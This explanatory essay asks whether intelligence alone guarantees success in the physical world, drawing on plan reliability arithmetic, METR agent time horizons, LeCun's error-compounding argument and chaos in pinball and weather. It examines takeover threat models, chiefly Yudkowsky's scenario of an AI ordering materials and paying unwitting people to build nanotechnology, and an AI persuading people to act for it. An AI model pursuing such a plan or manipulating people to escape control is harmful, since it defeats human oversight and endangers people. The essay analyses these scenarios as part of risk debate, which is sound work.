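# Whether intelligence alone guarantees success in the physical world: planning, feedback and the reach of text-only AI

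## What does it mean to say that intelligence does not guarantee success?

Debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often centre on how much a very intelligent system could do in the physical world. Some researchers expect that a machine far cleverer than any person would find a way to build whatever it needed, and could cause a global disaster if its goals were bad. Sceptics think this overrates intelligence. They argue that real projects go wrong for reasons nobody foresaw, and that people get them right by trying things and watching what happens, which a system that only thinks or writes cannot do. The boldest sceptics conclude that an AI model whose only output is text cannot cause a physical catastrophe, however intelligent it is.

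Chess shows why intelligence does not guarantee success. When White has a king and queen against a lone black king, and it is White's move, White can always force checkmate within ten moves. Computers have confirmed this by working out every such position to the end. Even a perfect player with the black king can only delay the loss if White plays correctly. Black has some hope against a beginner, because beginners blunder into stalemate and a skilful player can steer them towards it. Intelligence therefore helps Black, but it doesn't make up for the missing pieces.

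The same thing happens without an opponent. If the best of the three drugs available to a doctor cures one patient in ten, the doctor should give that drug and expect it to fail.

### Terms

Suppose someone writes a letter telling a traveller how to reach a remote farmhouse. The letter contains a plan, which is a sequence of actions chosen to reach a goal. The optimal plan is the one most likely to succeed given the planner's information and means, but its chance of success may still be low. If the writer has only a forty-year-old map, even the best letter they could write may not get the traveller to the farmhouse.

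Planners rarely need the optimal plan. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, several plans will usually be good enough. The optimal plan matters here because no other available plan is more likely to succeed. If even it would probably fail, more thought with the same information and means will not produce a plan that probably works.

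In an open-loop plan, the planner fixes every action in advance, and whoever carries it out does not look at the results. "Drive twelve kilometres, turn left, drive three more" is open-loop if the traveller follows it whatever the road looks like. In a closed-loop plan, later actions depend on what someone observes along the way, as in "If the bridge is closed, go back and take the main road." Feedback is information about the effects of an action that reaches the planner in time to change a later action. If the traveller phones the planner from the roadside and gets new directions, the call has provided feedback. One-shot success means reaching the goal at the first real attempt, with no earlier trial of the whole plan.

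Written instructions can rely on the reader to observe what happens. The writer of the letter that mentions the bridge never hears from the traveller again, but the journey is still closed-loop because the traveller can see the surroundings and adjust.

A text-only model is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce more of it) whose only output is text. It is still text-only if people or machines act on what it writes. Affordances are the actions available to a system in its situation, as distinct from how well it thinks.

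### Three claims that people run together

People who argue that thinking is not enough tend to slide between these:

1. The no-guarantee claim: intelligence never guarantees success.
2. The probable-failure claim: for complex physical goals, even the optimal plan made without feedback probably fails.
3. The no-catastrophe claim: therefore a text-only model cannot cause a physical catastrophe.

The claim that intelligence does not guarantee success is true, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it. It is also very weak, because it would hold even if a superintelligent planner's schemes succeeded 999 times in 1,000, and in that case it would reassure nobody.

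### From no guarantee to probable failure

To conclude that intelligence alone will probably fail, one must also assume that long plans can go wrong at many points, that a planner cannot know or compute some of what matters beforehand, and that the goal leaves little room for error. These empirical premises hold for some goals but not for others. Astronomers can give the date of an eclipse a century ahead and never need to correct it, but nobody can predict rain that far ahead.

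"Without feedback" is also ambiguous, because an agent that gets no feedback of its own may still benefit from feedback other people got earlier. A cook who follows a good bread recipe will probably get bread at the first attempt because earlier cooks tested and corrected the recipe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) includes this among the axioms of a theory of competence, stating that an agent with enough know-how, in the form of recipes and checklists, can get reliable results without much intelligence. The claim that an agent will probably fail without feedback is therefore plausible mainly for goals that have no tested recipe. To apply it to a language model, one has to ask how much of the necessary trial and error other people have already done and written down, since the model starts with a large part of that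 record.

The debate over these premises predates today's language models. In September 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published a short essay called *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. He was criticizing the idea of the Singularity, in which a smarter-than-human AI would design still smarter successors that would soon solve all technical problems. Kelly thought a smarter-than-human AI would probably arrive, quite possibly before 2045, but that "not much" would happen the day after. He argued that believers in an instant Singularity had confused intelligence with work, and he called their assumption that enough clever thought will solve any problem "thinkism".

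Kelly's main example was ageing. In his view, nobody will find out how cells age by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet and the experiments that would produce them can go only as fast as living cells allow. An AI also could not study the record of nuclear fission experiments and have working fusion a day later. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation helps, but someone has to check it against the real thing, which also takes time.

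Most of Kelly's argument concerns speed. He granted that a very capable AI would accelerate science but denied that it would do so overnight. In one place he went further, writing that an intelligence which runs no experiments, builds no prototypes and has no failures can have thoughts but not results. That is close to claiming that intelligence alone would probably fail, and he supports it with a few examples that suit it well, including ageing and fusion, where the data really were missing. The dispute is about whether most physical goals resemble these examples.

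*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, grants that science needs experiments but separates the question of how much evidence a conclusion takes from how fast anyone can gather it. It argues that people often have what they need and miss it. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows none flew until 1783. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of information. The reply also lists ways to learn faster in a laboratory, such as speeding up experiments, running them in parallel, shrinking them and choosing better ones. One machine of the time already carried out 1,536 chemical tests at once. The reply adds that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

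The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks because the participants picked out a face they already knew. The 168 bits only had to select among stored answers, which is very different from discovering a new one. The points about speed are better, but they describe an AI with robots, materials and money. The author acknowledges that the AI would have to amass physical and social capital and spend it on research. These points support claims about what a well-equipped AI with plenty of feedback could do, but they are little help in judging a plan made without equipment or feedback.

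Luuk has since turned a version of Kelly's point into a model. An agent chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. Its intelligence, b, is the probability that it picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, so the chance that its next test is productive is b + (1 − b)r. A test takes the same time whichever agent chose it. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a brilliant agent (b = 0.9) has a 0.91 chance of testing a productive one and an ordinary agent (b = 0.1) has a 0.19 chance, so the brilliant agent moves about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses get rarer, this advantage approaches a limit of nine times (0.9/0.1). In the simulations, a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, and even an agent with b = 1 needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one.

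How reassuring this is depends on the value of b chosen for an ordinary agent. With a baseline of b = 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000, and nobody knows which value fits human scientists. The model also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, as Luuk acknowledges, which Kelly's opponents think a superintelligence would have a lot of. It therefore shows what follows from Kelly's premise but does not test that premise. Here too, the agents eventually succeed, and the result concerns how long they take.

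*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a more direct reason to expect failure. It argues that additional reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in real-world domains, because noisy data about chaotic processes contain limited information. But it accepts that neural networks may extract knowledge that people have missed, such as the molecular factors behind some cancers, a partial concession on one of Kelly's examples.

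### From probable failure to no catastrophe

Most of this dispute concerns a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. An AI with internet access emails orders to commercial suppliers, then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to assemble the delivered materials. The result is a first piece of advanced nanotechnology, which builds the rest and gives the AI the means to overpower humanity.

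Critics doubt that such a plan could work at the first attempt. The plan predates 2022. Kelly quoted an early version in 2008 from a page of the Singularity Institute, the former name of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A later page from If Anyone Builds It, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, rests on a broader expectation that much of a smarter-than-human AI's power would come from advancing science and technology. That expectation could hold even if this scenario failed.

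In the version of the essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky argues that most of the danger comes from having to make a dangerous AI safe on the "first critical try", when human science normally relies on unlimited retries. So he accepts that intelligence does not guarantee success, and he comes close to accepting that human planners facing a hard problem will probably fail on their first attempt. He makes an exception for a sufficiently capable AI.

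In the scenario, the AI only sends messages and payments. To judge how much it could achieve that way, it helps to separate intelligence from affordances, as Bengio and colleagues do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and affordances as the range of actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind intact, has zero affordances, they write, and so cannot affect the world, however intelligent the person is. They add a third property, goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of lost human control that they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of those dangers.

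That patient is an extreme case, so a text-only model is less like the patient than it may appear. Many people with locked-in syndrome can still move their eyes, and the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI shut inside an isolated computer has some affordances, because its human operators interact with it. Luuk's corresponding axiom is that perfect intelligence and knowledge have negligible effect if an agent cannot act on the world "or communicate", and communicating is the one thing a text-only model does.

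Even if the probable-failure claim is right, the no-catastrophe claim does not follow from it. One reason is that "text-only" describes a model's output and does not limit its input, so a user can type in what happened and ask what to do next. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn a pure question-answering system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal and feeding it the observations that follow each action. The resulting plan is closed-loop, so the probable-failure claim does not apply to it.

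A plan that will probably fail can still succeed, especially if many people try. If twenty people independently try plans that each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would probably be lower, since plans from one model would tend to share their mistakes. Still, anyone who claims that such plans cannot succeed has to show that the chance per attempt is tiny or that there will be very few attempts.

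A catastrophe does not have to be a complex goal either. One route Luuk describes is a "disaster waiting to happen", in which machinery capable of great harm already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier, so nobody has to invent anything. Harm can also result from a plan's failure, without being anyone's goal. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the examples of a well-intentioned user who follows an erroneous recommendation and software that carries out a model's output without adequate checks.

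Sienicki and Sienicki write that a model that only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one with tools, but that its influence may be substantial if people or software act on what it produces. They acknowledge that this proves little, since anyone who alleges a catastrophe must still explain what action starts it, how the harm spreads and why the safeguards fail. Sceptics can fairly insist on that explanation. To defend the no-catastrophe claim, though, they must also assume that nobody with the means to do great harm would act on a model's text, or that the text would add nothing to what such a person could do anyway. The three properties that Bengio and colleagues require do not support this assumption, because they concern an AI that escapes human control. When a person misuses a model, that person supplies the goal and the affordances, and can also observe the results.

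## How fast does a plan's chance of success fall as it gets longer?

A physical project may take dozens or hundreds of actions, and any of them can go wrong. Sceptics often start by arguing that small risks at each step compound into a large risk overall. The arithmetic is correct, but it's harder to say whether it fits a particular plan, since real plans break its assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the chance of success.

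### The arithmetic

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went. The first two steps both succeed with probability p × p. Each further step multiplies this by p, so the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step plan has about a 37% chance of success (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each step is 90% reliable, a 20-step plan has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). Doubling a plan's length squares its chance of success, so a 40-step plan at 90% per step would succeed about 1.5% of the time.

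Turning the formula round gives the reliability that a plan of a given length requires. To succeed with probability s, its steps must each succeed with probability s^(1/n):

| Steps in the plan | Reliability per step for a 50% chance | Reliability per step for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 98.95% |
| 100 | 99.31% | 99.895% |
| 1,000 | 99.931% | 99.9895% |

To keep the same chance of success, a plan ten times as long needs steps that fail about a tenth as often. This is also a reason for optimism, because a planner who improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step can go from 69 steps to 693 before the chance of success drops to one half. So a plan's length is little help in estimating its chance of success without a reason to believe a particular value of p, the chance that each step succeeds.

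People often guess the chance that each step will fail, and they can guess wrong by ignoring how finely they have divided the plan. "Drive to the village" can be written as one step or four hundred. Dividing the drive doesn't make it more dangerous, because each small step is safer than the whole. Someone who lists four hundred steps and gives each a 1% chance of failure, because 1% sounds low, will get a pessimistic answer because of how they wrote the list.

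### When steps depend on each other

Steps often succeed or fail together. For example, every step of the 20-step plan might work if the traveller has the right map and fail otherwise. If the traveller has the right map 90% of the time, each step is still 90% reliable, but the whole plan succeeds 90% of the time instead of 12%. Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of success. A builder who overspends on the foundations has less money for the roof, so success at one step makes failure at another more likely.

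Steps are rarely equally reliable either, and a plan can't be more reliable than its weakest necessary step. Nineteen steps at 99.9% and one at 50% give a 49% chance overall, but almost all of the risk is in one step, so a planner can concentrate on it. Some steps also turn out to be unnecessary. If only eight of the 20 steps at 90% are necessary, the plan's chance rises from 12% to 43%.

A planner can also prepare several routes to the same goal. If five routes each have the 20-step plan's 12.2% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.122)⁵, or about 48%. This gain depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose all five rest on one belief about how a material behaves, which has a 15% chance of being true. If it is true, each route works 81% of the time, so each route's overall chance is still about 12%. Five routes together then succeed only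 about 15% of the time, because they all fail if the belief is false. More routes based on the same belief would not help. The planner would need a route that does not depend on the belief, but would not know to look for one without noticing that the others do.

Unless people try all the routes at once, they also have to notice that the first has failed while they still have enough time and material to try the second.

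### AI agents and longer tasks

The best data on how success falls with length come from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and keep acting towards a goal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to an agent's results predicts success half the time. The agents usually work several times faster than the humans.

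*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that these results follow another form of pⁿ, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. On this model, the agent has a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

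In this model, an hour's work carries the same risk however it is divided into steps. The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The best agent at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted third, given how noisy the data were. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

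A constant failure rate fit the human results less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, far more often than a constant rate would predict. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

Ord dropped the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted a result from Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had refitted the data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the overall scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically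 around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

The change makes a large difference for very long and very short tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed about once in a thousand tries. With k at 0.6, it would succeed about 6% of the time. That difference matters to anyone worried about what an agent might occasionally achieve. On short tasks, agents are less reliable than the half-life model implied. How much less is unclear. Ord notes that Hamilton's formula puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's own curve gives, and the data do not clearly favour either.

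The curve does not establish that agents get safer as they work through a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. Overall, 30% of tasks fail in the first hour. Only 24% of the remaining tasks fail in the second, because half of the riskier tasks have already failed. The overall failure rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in general that METR-style curves that suggest a falling rate are equally compatible with a constant or rising rate within each task.

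Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a task stay equally hard when the task gets longer. In four experiments with two openly available models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. For these models, p fell as n rose, so computing pⁿ from a p measured on short tasks would have overestimated their chance of success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, likewise reports that the failure rate accelerates. In one test, performance collapsed within 16 self-directed steps.

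### How far the horizons have moved

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 14 hours 30 minutes with 50% reliability and tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes with 80% reliability. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in early March, Cotra, who works there, put the 50% figure at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set contained too few very long tasks.

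METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal's account of it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no separate figure for 80% reliability.

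These lengths are rough, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the speed of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

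The gap between the two reliability levels bears most directly on long plans. In the February figures, the 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it a third. A year earlier, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper by Kwa and colleagues that introduced the measure, reported 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% ones. An agent that sometimes completes two days of work may still be unreliable on tasks that take an afternoon.

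Results from ordinary work look similar. OpenAI reported on its own researchers' use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% and 13% in March. If doubling a task's length squared the chance of success, 46% would have fallen to about 21%, so the October rate fell much less than the simple formula predicts. Success also varied widely by type of work, with an estimated rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

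Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to calculate that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the 80% horizon on real research work by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Faisal reports that this leaves horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a computer can mark. If he is right, METR's absolute figures are a poor guide to messy projects, which include most physical ones.

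### Failures that repeat

METR runs each task six times, which shows directly how correlated an agent's failures are. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, about 3% of tasks would have given the same result all six times.

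So running the agent again helps much less than the formula for independent attempts implies, because the agent usually failed again on tasks it had already failed. Five coin tosses would give at least one success 97% of the time, whereas five runs of this agent would solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, against about 60% expected under independence. A planner might do better by trying five deliberately different routes than by rerunning the agent.

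### What the agents could see

All of these agents work in a closed loop, running code, reading the error messages and changing what they do next. The failures in METR's data therefore come from errors that the agents missed or could not fix. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that had to choose every action in advance would presumably do much worse on such a task.

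Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes far better than an older GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. But some evidence suggests that better models can plan with less feedback, at least in software. METR says agents are faster than people partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go where a person would use trial and error.

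### Carrying out a plan that is already correct

A long task can fail because the plan was bad or because someone made a mistake while following a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second cause in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models both the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the plan by looking up supplied numbers and keeping a running total.

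The models still failed when the task became long enough. Sinha and colleagues argue that such failures come from mistakes in execution rather than an inability to reason. They also point out that small improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.5% would look like almost no progress on a test of single steps, but by the formula above it doubles the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

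More surprisingly, models became more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not remove it. Letting them write out intermediate reasoning before answering ("thinking") reduced it and let them carry out much longer tasks in one turn.

Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, but the chance of success is still pⁿ for a plan in which every step must succeed, because such a plan fails at the first error. The effect matters for plans that could survive an error, because the first mistake makes the next more likely and recovery harder.

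### Do errors in generated text compound?

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, has long applied the same arithmetic to language models. Most of today's models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. In posts on Twitter, LeCun argued that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He still called such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

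LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can undo one. If it were right, a text-only model could never write a long and correct plan. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked whether training might pull the text back towards the truth. A model can write a wrong line, detect that it contradicts an earlier one, and correct it. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post by a Stanford researcher, accepts the algebra but treats whether the formula applies as an empirical question: if a mathematical model with recoverable errors fits the data better, LeCun's formula does not describe the systems people use.

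Later results on long tasks fit much better with the assumption that a model can recover from its errors. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026), written after early access to the model, reports that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. Much of such a thread consists of files and program output, so suppose the model wrote only 100 million of those tokens. On LeCun's assumptions, it would need to make no more than about one fatal error per 140 million tokens to have an even chance of getting through them. It is far more likely that the model makes many mistakes and repairs most of them. Coherence is a lower standard than correctness, but a model that drifted steadily into nonsense, as LeCun expected, would not meet it.

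An agent in a long thread gets feedback from outside, though, because it can see when a program crashes. A model writing a physical plan without such feedback can fix only the mistakes it can find by thinking and rereading. The writer of the letter to the traveller can check that the distances add up and that no turning appears twice, but can't learn from rereading that the bridge closed last week.

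## What can no planner work out in advance?

The writer of the letter could have learned that the bridge had closed by phoning someone who lived beside it. Other gaps in a planner's knowledge are harder to fill. The plan may depend on a fact that nobody has measured, or on a chaotic system, in which small errors about the present grow exponentially into large errors about the future. It may also need a calculation too large for any computer to finish, even if the planner knows every fact and equation involved.

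These obstacles have different remedies. Measurement reveals unknown facts, but it helps little against chaos and does not shorten calculations.

### Facts nobody has measured

Kelly's examples of ageing and particle physics both show this problem, but it also arises where scientists understand the theory well. Even a planner with perfect knowledge of physics could not precisely predict the electrical properties of a particular block of silicon without knowing its temperature, how regularly its atoms are arranged, and which impurities got in during manufacture.

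Intelligence can partly make up for missing facts, but only if the available evidence contains some trace of them. Someone who reads a week of a stranger's messages can probably work out the stranger's native language and make a fair guess at their age. But no amount of thought will reveal the name of the stranger's first cat if a previous owner chose it, because nothing in the messages depends on that name.

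The planner may also be able to do without the fact. An engineer who doesn't know what is in a block of silicon can buy another block from a supplier who certifies its purity.

### How chaos limits a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with a small error that grows by the same proportion every day. After t days, the error is the initial error multiplied by e^(λt), where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) sets the speed of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the forecast's horizon:

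t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon only slowly. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days. A thousandfold improvement is about ten halvings, so it adds about 20 days. Another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in all.

Tolerance for error matters as much as measurement in this formula. A plan that can withstand a thousand times as much error also gains the planner 20 days, provided that the larger error is still within the system's normal range of variation.

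*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies this reasoning to an idealised pinball table. A ball bounces between three round disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the planner expected, it hits the disk's curved edge at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles this difference, and the actual path then diverges from the expected one until the ball reaches the next disk. If the disks have radius R and are at least a distance L apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is five for disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart.

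Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the error grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so the planner cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. If the planner could aim only to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast would fail after six or seven bounces. Aiming ten thousand times more precisely therefore gains fewer than six bounces, and quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from going much further.

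In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Once chaos has amplified microscopic uncertainty to a visible scale, even this superintelligence cannot recover the lost information by reasoning. They conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems and that some tasks have a low ceiling on skill.

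Pinball itself seems to be a counterexample, since some people are extremely good at it. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits what players can do, but critics in the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, think it refutes his argument. They point out that players want a high score, and that a limit on predicting bounces doesn't limit the score. One commenter cites professionals who can play for days without losing a ball.

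The critics are right about scores, but the professionals watch the ball and react to it. A planner who must fix every flipper movement before launch cannot do that, and so faces Heninger's limit whenever the ball is among the disks. The limit therefore matters most for open-loop plans that must pass through something chaotic.

Many plans don't require predicting unpredictable things, and a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that an AI asked to solve a problem would look for one of those. Another commenter objects that Heninger and Johnson conflate whether some things are beyond any mind with whether there is much room for improvement above the human level. There could be much room for improvement even if some things are beyond any mind.

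### How close were weather forecasters to the limit?

Heninger and Johnson use weather as their classic example of chaos. They write that simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the place do better. Weather is also a good test of how much better than humans a forecaster could be, because AI models have recently taken on forecasting after meteorologists had worked on it for decades.

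Weather forecasts still had some room to improve. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that previously took about a decade. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Its data is on a grid of 28 by 28 km, far coarser than forecasters had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength, and Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why that is enough.

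The model has also done well in live use. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the Miami television station Local 10, reports that in the season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and roughly matched them on strength. But its forecasts varied more between runs. Its predicted path for Hurricane Lowell swung back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily towards the right answer, and a steady forecast is easier to use when deciding whether to evacuate people. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf Coast in October, conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, but the AI model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the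 start.

So human forecasters had not reached the limit, and a better method got more out of the available data. But the gain was one day, and that day fell well within the period meteorologists already considered predictable.

The length of that period is less certain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual figure of two weeks to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. Later work extended it only slightly. One study found that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

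The horizon formula may overestimate how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, because it assumes that small and large errors grow at the same rate. In standard theory, errors about the smallest movements of air grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, even perfect measurement could add no more than two days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues call this the "real" butterfly effect in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) and say it sets the upper limit on predicting the atmosphere.

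The best AI weather models do not reproduce this effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they did not capture the rapid early growth of very small errors well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this is part of why the models forecast so well. The models' training data leave out small, fast movements, so the models learn the average effect of those movements on large weather patterns without the errors that come with tracking each one. In a simplified mathematical system, leaving out the fast variables and taking longer time steps made errors in the slow variables grow about eight times more slowly.

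This shows that a forecaster can sometimes predict further ahead by ignoring detail. It also gives reason to be cautious about estimates of what is impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models learn from about 40 years of records. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to the present one, but neural networks learn general patterns and can apply what they learn from one region to another.

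Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit itself. Using GraphCast, another AI weather model, they adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the output matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts adjusted over a longer period, some skill remained after 33 days. They infer that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for at least that long, and that small errors may affect it less than standard theory holds.

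Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to a different AI model, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Their result is a good reason to doubt that nature limits forecasts to two weeks, but it doesn't yet give planners a way to forecast further ahead.

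### Are people chaotic?

Heninger and Johnson also apply chaos to human behaviour. They argue that if even a superintelligence cannot predict how a person will respond, it will find it harder to manipulate that person and to keep precise control over them for long. This matters for any plan in which an AI has to persuade people to act for it.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for chaos in the brain. Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions like those in a living animal. The retina's response becomes chaotic when a light flashes at it more than 15 times a second. Brain activity during an epileptic seizure is clearly chaotic, but researchers disagree about normal brain activity, where it is hard to tell chaos from noise. AI Impacts rejects the strong claim that people are unpredictable in general, since some behaviour is easy to predict long in advance. It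 concludes that some brain activity is unpredictable beyond about a second, and that nobody could completely predict or control a brain.

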